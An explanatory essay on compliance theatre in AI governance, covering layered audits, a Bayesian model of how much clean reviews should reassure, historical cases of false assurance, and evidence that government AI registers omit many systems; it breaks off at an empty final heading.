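# Compliance theatre in AI governance: how oversight creates false assurance over poorly documented systems

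## What compliance theatre means and how AI oversight is arranged

Compliance theatre is oversight that appears to provide control but cannot find or correct serious faults. AI governance is the set of rules and checks by which organisations and states try to keep artificial intelligence systems safe and lawful. Compliance theatre in this field looks like ordinary oversight, with a policy, a committee, a list of systems, a risk form for each system and a yearly audit. A company may have all of these and still not know that the model sorting its job applicants rejects older people at twice the rate of younger ones.

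*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists compliance theatre as one of eight "governance traps" and describes it as substituting process for outcome. The description is useful but a little broad, because some processes, such as re-running a model's tests, do find faults. An activity is a control rather than theatre if it could have found a serious fault, and got it fixed, had there been one.

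Compliance theatre produces false assurance, which is more confidence in a system than the evidence warrants. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, defines assurance as a statement "intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence" in how an organisation governs itself and handles risk, judged against established criteria. Whether a review justifies that increase depends on its coverage (the chance that a fault is visible to the reviewer) and its detection rate (the chance that the reviewer notices and reports a visible fault).

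Audit washing means using a weak audit to lend credibility to a system or practice that does not deserve it. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, warned that AI auditing risks becoming audit washing unless the law specifies audits better and auditors become more independent. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, traces part of the audits' weakness to the auditing standard, which an auditor can satisfy, on one reading, without delivering what its creators intended.

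Compliance theatre can consist entirely of true statements, whereas fraud requires a knowing falsehood, such as invented test results or the signature of a reviewer who never looked. Compliance theatre also differs from an honest audit of limited scope, because readers of the audit learn where its limits lie. For example, an auditor might test one hiring model for one kind of bias on last year's applicants and say so on the first page. Most of what could go wrong lies outside the test, but nobody who reads that page has reason to believe otherwise. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists what such a report can contain: what was in and out of scope, a statement on the auditor's independence, a summary of the work, and the level of assurance.

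*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that accountants use two main levels of assurance. "Reasonable" assurance is the stronger, but it is not a guarantee, and the auditor may still miss serious problems. For "limited" assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement. The less the auditor examines, the easier it is to say truthfully that nothing did. The critics Gow and Kells, cited in the same work, argue that terms like "reasonable assurance" deliberately "border on nonsense". That seems too harsh when a report spells out its scope, but a reader who sees only the conclusion can easily be misled.

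### From the running system to the regulator

An oversight layer is any body or step that checks AI use. Organisations often arrange these layers using the IIA's Three Lines Model, in which managers run the work and own its risks, specialist functions such as risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal audit checks both on behalf of the board. The IIA published a new version, written mainly for boards, as one of its *Statements of Position* on July 8, 2026. Mims (2026) reported in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that it keeps the core structure. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to companies that provide AI. All the roles operate at the same time, but much of what each layer knows comes from the layer below.

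When a lender buys a model to score loan applications, the team that buys and runs the model has the most direct access to it. The team receives the model and whatever manuals and test results the vendor supplies, and can observe the model in use. It reports upward by submitting a register entry and a set of records. The register is the organisation's list of the AI systems it builds, buys or uses. Records are any documents that describe a system or a control, such as a risk assessment or a log.

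The risk and compliance function receives those entries and records, questions the team about them, and reports on risk to senior management and often to the board. It can challenge the team hard, but it is still part of management and, in the IIA's words, "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines".

Internal audit is a unit inside the organisation that answers to the board and takes no management decisions. It receives the risk function's reports and the team's records, and under the IIA's model it also has free access to the people and data it needs. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust the risk officer's reports. According to the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence*, internal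 audit can also offer assurance to regulators and external auditors. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett observed that most big technology companies had an internal audit team, which often neglected AI's risks to society, while medium-sized research laboratories usually had no such team.

Auditors also rely on one another's work. Under the IIA's Standard 9.5, chief audit executives are to coordinate with other assurance providers and "consider relying upon their work". The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) goes further, recommending that risk, compliance and audit staff pool their information and reporting. It cites a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which only 9% said their organisation had a mature arrangement of this kind. The aim is sensible, since duplicate checks cost money and isolated ones leave gaps. But if internal audit relies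 on the risk function's reading of a form, the board receives two favourable opinions based on a single review of the evidence.

The outside auditor or certifier receives documents from the auditee, the organisation under audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* sets out a procedure in which the auditor compares the documents with the audit criteria and then verifies them, for instance by examining official communication logs or watching someone repeat a computation. The repeated computation yields direct evidence, which the auditor gathers from the system or the work itself. An auditor who only reads records and asks questions has done a desk review.

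An outsider's findings reach boards, customers and regulators in several forms. An audit is an independent assessment of a defined target against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable. A certificate is a certifier's declaration that a system or an organisation has met a named standard. A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's report on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Those five subjects do not include whether an AI model treats people fairly. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that the report is not a certificate, and according to the Journal of Accountancy, it includes a detailed description of the company's system and controls.

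At the far end, the regulator receives audit reports, certificates and the organisation's own filings. It then issues permissions or penalties, or takes no action and so gives the impression that all is well. The regulator can be far removed from the running system. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes very large online platforms assess the risks they create and submit to a yearly outside audit. In Goodman and Trehu's 2022 reading of the act, the auditor had to verify that the platform had carried out its assessment and that its countermeasures fitted its own findings, but did not have to assess the risks afresh. On that reading, the regulator relies on an auditor's check of the platform's self-assessment.

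*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that committees, audits and reporting duties can multiply while real authority over AI systems weakens, because control depends on aligning accountability, authority, technical access and the ability to intervene. This is a conjecture about organisations, not a measured effect.

### Where the idea comes from

Sociologists described the pattern decades before AI audits existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations keep elaborate formal structures of departments, programmes and policies when researchers kept finding that these were only loosely connected to daily work. They argued that the structures provide legitimacy. Society holds firm beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, and an organisation that adopts the expected parts appears responsible and protects itself from charges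 of negligence, whether or not the parts work.

An organisation gets into trouble when someone compares its formal structure with its actual work. Forcing the two to match, Meyer and Rowan wrote, "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So organisations let them drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and rely on trust instead of checking. Hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspections continue, but only as a ceremony. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies also accept credentials at face value, because doing so is less disruptive than inspecting. Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where buyers can easily judge what they get. By that reasoning, a translation app has less room for compliance theatre than a model that scores loan applicants, since a rejected applicant rarely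 learns whether the score was right.

They also expected organisations to keep inspection to a minimum, but companies now advertise their audits. In *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published in 1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, from medical audits to teaching audits. He argued that people expect more of audits than audits can deliver. Organisations meanwhile reshaped their work to make it auditable. Later writers took up the idea behind the book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, that checking can itself be a ceremony and that an audit can reassure the people who receive it regardless of what the auditor could see.

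On the day his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power wrote in The Independent that society needs audits, often very demanding ones, but that Britain had gone wrong by spreading a narrow conception of them. In *The audit society - second thoughts*, Power (2000) conceded that many of the claims in his book *The Audit Society* needed more empirical support.

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Trehu, of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, applied this worry to algorithms. They liken audit washing to greenwashing and describe it as a way to "claim credit without doing the work". One of their cases is a privacy assessment of Google, of the kind the US Federal Trade Commission often requires in settlements over privacy violations. Such an assessment measures a company against its own goals rather than an outside standard. Google's suggested perfect compliance during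 a period when the company lost several court rulings, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Another case is HireVue, which advertised that its AI hiring product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditors' independence and the audit's scope, and anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

The longest case in Goodman and Trehu, by contrast, is a severely critical audit. In 2020 outside auditors commissioned by Facebook published an 89-page report criticising the company's record on civil rights. But the report contained no concrete commitment from Facebook to correct the faults, and Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, said that without action it was "a road map without a vehicle". Such a review can still become compliance theatre if nobody has to correct the faults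 it finds and the company cites it as proof of control. The Facebook audit was not explicitly about algorithms. Goodman and Trehu's cases are also hand-picked, so they make audit washing plausible but do not show how common it is.

### Whether the word accuses people of bad faith

Compliance theatre is a claim about what a review could have found, whether or not the reviewers were sincere. The word "theatre" is still open to the fair complaint that it suggests people know they are performing, when those who fill in risk forms and sign audit opinions may believe what they write. Meyer and Rowan would agree with the complaint about motives. They wrote that the confidence and good faith which ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", and that it may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They also declined to judge whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.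 The lender's case shows how sincere reviewers can fall short as easily as cynical ones.

In March the team accurately completes the risk assessment for its loan model and enters the model in the register. In June the vendor installs a new version under the same product name. The team assumes it is a routine update and doesn't revise the assessment. Meanwhile, the marketing department subscribes to a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans, and nobody there thinks of it as an AI system that should be registered. In September the risk officer reads the March assessment, asks sensible questions and gets honest answers. Internal audit samples twenty systems from the register, finds a signed assessment for each and tells the board that the control works as designed. The outside auditor reads internal audit's file, rechecks a few of the twenty and gives an opinion within the agreed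 scope. The regulator, which has few staff and more serious cases to pursue, receives the opinion and closes the file.

Each person did their job honestly and diligently, and relied on colleagues they had good reason to trust. Organisations have to work this way, because nobody has time to repeat every check made below them. Yet the board now believes that the lender has its AI under control, based on evidence about a model that stopped running in June and none about the chatbot. Schuett names poor implementation of the Three Lines Model as a common obstacle, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* calls for a clear allocation of duties. The lender could have allocated its duties clearly and still had the same result, because no one was responsible for comparing the register with what the company was actually running.

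A team leader who learns in October that the June version behaves differently, and lets the clean opinion stand, has begun to deceive. Where everyone has acted in good faith, looking for a culprit can do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that the mere presence of overseers may create an illusion of control, and that responsibility for failures sometimes shifts from designers and organisations to individual overseers, who become scapegoats. If the lender replaced its risk officer, the new one would read the same March assessment.

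## How much a clean review should change belief

The lender's board was right to be somewhat reassured by its clean reviews. If reviewers could have found a fault but didn't, a fault is less likely than before the review. How much less likely depends on four quantities.

For an AI system picked at random from an organisation, p is the chance that it has a serious fault, r the chance that it appears in the register, m the chance that its record shows the fault, and d the detection rate. Reviewers who work from the register and the records can see a fault only if the system is in the register and its record shows the fault, so coverage is c = r × m. We assume for now that they never report a fault where there is none.

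The system is faulty and the reviewers report nothing with probability p(1 − cd). They report nothing, whether the system is faulty or sound, with probability 1 − pcd. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, divides the first figure by the second:

chance of a fault, given no report of one = p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcd)

If p = 0.2, r = 0.8, m = 0.5 and d = 0.9, an organisation with 1,000 systems has 200 faulty ones. Of these, 160 are in the register, 80 of those have records that show the fault, and the reviewers report 72. The other 928 systems have no reported fault, but 128 of them are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to 13.8%. A reader who assumes full coverage would think the reviewers had caught 180 of the 200, leaving 20 faulty systems among 820, and would put the chance at 2.4%.

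The inputs are illustrative. Real registers and records do have gaps, but the 0.8 and the 0.5 don't come from a survey. The location of the 128 remaining faults matters more. Forty are in systems missing from the register, and 80 are in systems whose records don't show them. Only eight were visible to the reviewers, so better reviewers could find at most those eight.

Two of the assumptions may make a clean review seem more reassuring than it is. If reviewers wrongly flag a tenth of the sound systems in the register, fewer sound systems remain among those not flagged, and the chance of a fault in that group rises to 14.8%. The example also assumes that unregistered systems are no worse than registered ones, although a team that skips registration may skip testing too. Suppose that 40% of unregistered systems and 15% of registered ones are faulty, which keeps the overall rate at 20%. The chance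 of a fault after a clean review is then 15.4%. The formula still works if r stands for the chance that a *faulty* system is in the register, which is now 60%. If instead the unregistered systems are all small, harmless tools and every fault is in the register, the chance is 12.1%.

### Several reviews of the same file

Organisations usually respond to doubt about a review by adding another. At the lender, the risk officer, internal audit and the outside auditor all relied on one file. Suppose three such reviewers each miss a tenth of the visible faults, independently of one another. Together they miss one in a thousand, so d rises to 0.999 and the chance of a fault falls to 13.1%. The reader who assumes full coverage now puts that chance at 0.025%, or one in 4,000. The two extra reviews lowered the actual chance by less than one percentage point but divided the reader's estimate by almost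 a hundred. Even perfect reviewers, however many there were, could not bring the chance below 13.0% by reading the same file.

Better records lower the chance far more than extra readers do. With m raised to 1, so that the record of every faulty system in the register shows the fault, a single review brings the chance down to 6.5%. Even a mediocre test of the systems themselves lowers it more than two excellent extra readers would. If the first review is combined with a test that catches only half the faults in registered systems, whatever the records show, the chance falls to 9.5%.

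Safety engineers stack imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will hold when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this idea to techniques for making AI systems behave safely, not to audits, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases. Dung and Mai therefore argue that research should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances over one that fails less often.

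Reviewers can share blind spots even when the file is complete, for instance because they trained on the same checklist. Suppose that half of the faults one reviewer misses are ones that none of the three would recognise. With full coverage, three clean reviews then leave a 1.2% chance of a fault, about fifty times the figure for independent reviewers. At 40% coverage, shared blind spots hardly matter because most faults don't show in the file that all three reviewers read. The chance of a fault after three clean reviews stays between 13.1% and 13.8%, however much the reviewers' misses overlap.

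The search for a crashed airliner shows a similar shared weakness in physical equipment. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and picked up nothing. In 2010 French investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method, which applies the review formula to many possible locations. The analysts took the probability of each location, multiplied it by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to one.

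The team gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The team leaned towards the second case and used 77%. In April 2011 searchers found the wreck in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators tested it, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both had probably failed.

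### The audit risk model

Financial auditors have used a similar calculation for decades. *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. The traditional model calculates audit risk by multiplying three other risks. Inherent risk is how prone an item in the accounts is to material error without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls will neither prevent such an error nor catch it in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will miss it.

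For AI systems, inherent risk times control risk corresponds to p, the chance that a serious fault exists despite the organisation's own controls. Detection risk is 1 − cd. In the worked example, multiplying p by 1 − cd gives 0.2 × 0.64, or 12.8%, which is the chance, before the audit, that a fault exists and the auditor will miss it. A board holding a clean report needs the chance that a fault exists given that the auditor has reported nothing, which is 13.8% by the formula.

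In *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, the Canadian auditor Donald Leslie (1984) compared the two calculations for an audit whose checks would together miss 3% of material errors. When the chance of an error beforehand was 25%, multiplying it by the miss rate gave 0.75%, close to the true chance of 0.99% after a clean audit. At 75%, the product was 2.25%, but the true chance was 8.26%. If the auditor already knew there was an error, the product was 3%, when the right answer was 100%. Leslie recommended a Bayesian version, which is equivalent to the formula above without the split between coverage and detection. Woodhead (1992) wrote in *Audit Risk Modelling* that there had until recently been two main approaches, the multiplicative one in the US and UK and the Bayesian one in Canada, but that newer work had substantially changed the framework.

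Coverage and detection should be separated because the term "detection risk" suggests a matter of the auditor's skill. PCAOB ties it to how effective the procedures are and how carefully the auditor applies them. A careful auditor with an incomplete file still has a high detection risk, and more care won't reduce it. According to IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the general standard for audits outside the US, an auditor can never be certain of having complete information, and more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. If the board in the worked example wants at most a 5% chance of a fault after a clean review, it needs coverage of about 88% with a detection rate of 0.9. With coverage of 40%, even perfect detection would not meet that target.

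Critics of the audit risk model have long complained that its factors are not independent, since weak controls and frequent errors tend to go together. Leslie replied that whether they do depends on the business. A bank that left its securities on office tables would soon lose them, but a maker of two-ton concrete supports would waste money on armed guards. He counted controls that prevent errors as part of the prior chance of an error, and treated controls that detect errors as a separate step. The AI version also avoids the problem if its terms are defined carefully, so that r describes faulty systems and m describes faulty systems in the register.

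Leslie conceded a deeper simplification, which is treating errors as either present or absent when they vary in size. His example was a sample of 115 items with no errors, where an error rate of 3% would count as material. The sample would be strong evidence against a material error if the only alternative were no errors at all. But if the true rate was equally likely to be just above or just below 3%, the clean sample left the chance of a material error at almost 50%. A hiring model whose bias is close to the legal limit poses the same difficulty, which a formula that sorts systems into faulty and sound does not capture.

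### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity probatively blind if it gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". The extreme case in the formula is cd = 0, where the review cannot reveal a fault. The chance of a fault is then p both before and after the review, however many hours the reviewers spent.

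Their clearest example is the Boeing 787 battery, which caught fire on one aircraft and failed in flight on another in January 2013. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, CT-scanned every battery for debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. Accident investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show either defect. In the terms used here, r was 1 and m was 0 for those defects.

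The batteries' safety analysis was also layered. GS Yuasa's engineers drove a steel nail through a cell, and from this single documented test the company concluded that a short circuit would not spread from one cell to the next. Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures, and Boeing used Thales's analysis. Federal Aviation Administration staff then reviewed Boeing's work knowing that three companies had already found the batteries safe. Both incidents happened within the aircraft's first 52,000 flight hours.

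Rae and Alexander distinguish probatively blind reviews from reviews that nobody carried out. By their definition, the risk officer's reading of the lender's March assessment was probatively blind because it could not reveal a fault in the June version. The unregistered chatbot had no review. The distinction is less clear when a board takes a clean opinion to cover all of its AI, because the board then gains confidence about the chatbot too.

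The evidence for probative blindness comes from four disasters, which the researchers chose because investigators had documented them thoroughly. These cases show that probatively blind checks exist in serious organisations with good engineers, but not how common they are. The researchers also say that the mechanisms they describe are visible only in hindsight. The formula has an advantage here, because anyone can ask before a review starts which faults its evidence could show.

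### Whether anyone can measure these probabilities

No real company knows its p, and few could put a number on m or d. In financial auditing, IFAC calls risk assessment a matter of judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement" and lets auditors decide whether to use a mathematical model. Experts may not be able to supply reliable numbers either. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) question whether expert estimates of safety risk deserve the confidence they inspire. This uncertainty is a good reason not to give a figure as precise as "13.8%" in a board report.

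It does much less damage to the comparison between coverage and skill. A clean review multiplies the odds of a fault (the chance of a fault divided by the chance of none) by 1 − cd, and p does not appear in that factor. At 40% coverage no review can cut the odds by more than 40%, whether the organisation's systems are mostly good or mostly bad. People who disagree widely about p should therefore still agree that a reader who assumes full coverage is badly misled:

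| Chance of a fault before the review | After a clean review with 40% coverage | What a reader who assumes full coverage believes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 39.0% | 9.1% |

Rough judgments can also be useful if people make them honestly. Stone and colleagues used subjective probabilities to estimate where Flight 447 had landed because they couldn't repeat the crash to measure frequencies. They capped the sensors' detection rate at 90% because, in their experience, manufacturers and operators are optimistic about it. Aircraft and ships had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris, and the analysts assigned a 70% chance that this search had been largely ineffective for reasons they didn't know. Searchers using their maps found the wreck within a week. This is only one success, and the analysts had data on beacon survival in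 earlier crashes, while an organisation guessing at the quality of its own records has less evidence.

False precision is a danger. Before the space shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's last, a NASA report put the chance that no insulating foam would break off one part of the fuel tank at 99%. According to Rae and Alexander's study of probative blindness, the calculation left out several known foam losses and treated flights with no record of a loss as flights without one. It therefore took m to be 1. A later review put the chance of a loss at about 10%, not 1%.

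The Flight 447 analysts later wrote that they should have estimated the location of the wreck and the failure of the beacons together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that this would have kept two possibilities open after the ships heard nothing: that the beacons had failed, or that they were working and the sensors had missed them.

The lender's internal auditors, who sampled twenty systems and found nothing wrong, could reason the same way. If a fifth of the systems were faulty and the records showed every fault, auditors with a detection rate of 0.9 would find all twenty files clean only about 2% of the time. If the records never showed faults, the auditors would find all twenty clean every time. So this result suggests either that the systems are much better than anyone supposed or that the files don't show faults. The auditors could find out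 which by testing the twenty systems, but not by reading more files.

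## AI systems missing from the register

The auditors drew all twenty of the lender's sampled systems from the register, so testing them would reveal nothing about the marketing department's chatbot, which isn't listed there. In the worked example, r, the chance that a system appears in the register, was 0.8. Most evidence on real registers comes from governments, which often have to list their AI systems and whose auditors publish their findings.

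### How organisations fill a register

A central office adopts a definition of AI and sends every department a request, usually a form. Each department decides which of its systems fit the definition, describes them, and normally assigns each one a risk class, which determines how much checking follows. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. For limited-risk systems, an organisation mainly has to tell people they are dealing with AI, and minimal-risk systems carry no further duties under the act.

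*Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), documents this process on a large scale. The Court used the AI Act's definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce an output. This excludes simple decision trees written by people. The Court asked 70 public bodies to list the AI systems they were using, their current experiments and those from the past five years, and to estimate a risk class for each.

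All 70 bodies replied, reporting 433 systems in total. The auditors contacted bodies that had left columns empty but, as they state in the report, did not test whether the answers were correct or the lists complete. The survey therefore has the same weakness as any register built from self-reports.

### Where systems drop out

A narrow definition of which AI systems must be reported leaves some out of the register. New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025, covered only AI that could "directly impact the public" and left out back-office tools. Zou (2026) reported in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* that only 13 of roughly 100 agencies appeared in the inventory, with 19 systems between them. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that software for ranking permit applications or flagging cases for investigation may seem internal but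 could reasonably count as affecting the public. Employers can similarly decide that a hiring tool falls outside a law's definition.

According to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026), the Dutch data protection authority found that organisations often mislabel AI systems as mere algorithms. The authority's own *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025) points out that fairly simple algorithms that use no AI also help to award and recover benefits. A register limited to AI can omit these algorithms even if every department applies the definition of AI correctly.

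Other systems are left out because the people asked to report them don't know about them. Of the 287 Dutch systems that were in use or under trial, 83 came from an outside supplier. One organisation told the Algemene Rekenkamer that IT products increasingly have a substantial AI component, so there was a real chance of bringing in AI unknowingly. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software a department bought years ago. The department makes no new purchase, so nothing prompts it to update the register.

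Staff also introduce AI themselves. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer connects a program to an outside model using a personal or team access key, and the experiment later becomes part of a product without a formal review. Office workers can use AI without programming, through private chatbot accounts. The Dutch survey excluded such personal use, so none of it is among the 433 systems.

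AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, make it harder to distinguish a personal tool from an organisation's system. If an employee at the lender sets up an agent to sort customer complaints, it does the lender's work under that employee's login but may never appear in the register. In early 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned about the security risks of agents such as OpenClaw, which was quickly gaining popularity (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026).

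Suppliers may in turn pass their customers' data to other companies, known as subprocessors. DataGrail, which sells privacy-management software, examined the data protection documents of 2,400 popular business software providers that advertise AI capabilities. LaCasse reported in *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* that 63.6% failed to disclose processing by another AI company. DataGrail's chief executive said suppliers may not know what their own subprocessors pass on.

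DataGrail has a commercial interest in the problem, and a sample of companies that advertise AI cannot establish the rate for all suppliers. An undisclosed subprocessor also makes a register entry incomplete rather than missing. But if the lender learned that a particular language model leaked data, it could not use its register to find out which of its products ran on that model.

A system can be in the register and still escape review because of its risk class. Dutch organisations classed 155 of their 287 live systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not classify the other 42. "There's an incentive to classify an AI system as minimal risk," said Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, in its *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*.

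Three bodies that used AI to compare fingerprints each gave it a different risk class: minimal, limited or high. All three could be right, because the AI Act classifies uses rather than technologies. The auditors did not reclassify any systems, so their report shows that there is an incentive to choose a lower class, but not how many organisations acted on it. California's state agencies reported no high-risk uses of AI last year, according to Zou, despite public controversies over several programmes.

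### How large the gaps are

Only 22 of the 433 Dutch systems, or 5%, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. This figure makes the register look worse than it was, because 141 of the systems had already ended and organisations did not have to publish every system. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register covered only 18% of those.

Of the 287 live systems in the same survey, 132 had a risk assessment, 81 did not, and for 74 the organisation didn't know. The often-cited finding that more than half had no assessment includes those 74. Some organisations said their experiments were at too early a stage. That is a fair reason for a small trial, but a third of the systems that organisations themselves considered high-risk also had no assessment.

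The Dutch register has since grown, reaching 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 in January, according to *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter from the interior ministry to parliament. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that in July 2025 more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. The ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, and asked the central government's internal auditors to test the register's quality and completeness.

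Ministries identified 370 algorithms in a separate inventory for the AI Act. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ministries and their agencies had 199 algorithms in the public register in the summer of 2025 and 232 at the end of the year. The year-end total is 63% of 370, but the share of inventoried algorithms in the register could be smaller, since the register also accepts algorithms that are not AI.

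The authority also found that, of the entries added or changed between June and December 2025, almost 20% concerned secure email or the anonymising of documents, while 15% concerned municipalities' core work in welfare and care. The entries included some high-impact systems, such as one that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend. Registering many email tools does little to raise the share of faulty systems that reviewers can see.

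US federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. The findings are now three years old and mostly concerned flaws in the entries, such as a missing project stage, so they did not measure how many systems agencies had left out.

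In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found omissions in the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The inventory listed 126 uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the inventory left out several AI tools that IRS officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. These are among the uses where an error could do the most harm. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

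The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. These included identifying every existing contract involving AI and telling staff that the inventory should also include contracted and sensitive law-enforcement tools, with limited exceptions.

The Small Business Administration did not publish an AI inventory until March 2026, although the requirements had been in development since 2020. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), its officials could not determine why, citing turnover among the responsible staff and a lack of documentation.

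In New York City, the state comptroller's follow-up audit of August 27, 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own AI tools, and that some of its risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that agencies were not clearly reporting their use and that there was still no consensus on what counts as AI. The city's technology office replied that its March report had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That may reflect better reporting, but the number could also rise while agencies bought new tools faster than they reported them.

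None of these studies gives a value for r, because nobody counted the systems missing from both lists.

### The completeness test

Auditors cannot find unlisted AI systems by sampling the register, however large the sample. To test whether the register is complete, auditors look for AI systems in use and then check whether each one is listed. Financial auditors search for unrecorded debts in the same way, by starting from suppliers' invoices and checking whether each one appears in the ledger.

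The auditor can start from several kinds of evidence, and each has its own gaps:

| Starting point | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing records | Paid products and subscriptions | Free tools, and AI features added under an old contract |
| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Models on the organisation's own machines or inside a supplier's product |
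| Model-usage bills | Programs that staff built on an outside model | Tools on private accounts |
| Staff interviews | Free tools and new features in familiar software | Anything that people forget, hide or don't recognise as AI |

Journalists at New York Focus tested the New York State inventory in this way, using contract records and public statements. Zou reported that the Department of Motor Vehicles had used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010, but the inventory listed only two of its other tools. Contract records showed that the State Police used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. The State Police did not appear in the inventory, although another agency had listed the same product. The inventory also omitted chatbots at seven or more county social services departments.

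The journalists could see only the published list, and agencies could ask for sensitive tools to be left out of it. Some of the missing systems may therefore have been in the state's internal records. Spokespeople did not clarify whether the State Police had submitted anything. An auditor with access to the unpublished submissions could have determined whether agencies had reported the missing systems.

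Suppose the lender's register contains 60 systems, all still running. The lender's internal auditors go through a year of payments and find 50 AI products in use, of which only 30 are in the register. The 20 missing products include the marketing department's chatbot, which the auditors found through a monthly charge on a company card.

The auditors can now estimate r as 30 out of 50, or 60%. If the register also contains 60% of the AI systems that the payments did not reveal, its 60 entries come from about 100 systems. About 40 are therefore missing from the register, and the auditors have found half of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it and count the marked fish in the next.

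The estimate depends on registered and unregistered systems being equally likely to show up in the payments. They probably aren't, because a department that buys software through the official process is also more likely to register it. The auditors therefore check the network logs and find 12 free tools, only one of which is in the register. They have now found 62 systems, 31 of them registered. That lowers the estimate of r to 50% and raises the estimated total to 120, so about 60 systems are missing. Private accounts on employees' own phones could raise the total further.

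If r is 0.5 instead of 0.8 and the other numbers from the earlier worked example stay the same, the chance of a fault after a clean review is 16.2% rather than 13.8%. Registering every missing system would lower it to 12.1%, but no further, because in that example half of the faults in registered systems do not show in their records.

A completeness test can also justify confidence. If the auditors drew 30 AI products at random from the payments and found all 30 in the register, they would have good evidence that the register covers most paid products. A register that contained only 90% of them would pass that test about 4% of the time. The board would still not know whether the register covers free tools, because those don't appear in the payments.

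### The cost and privacy limits of discovery

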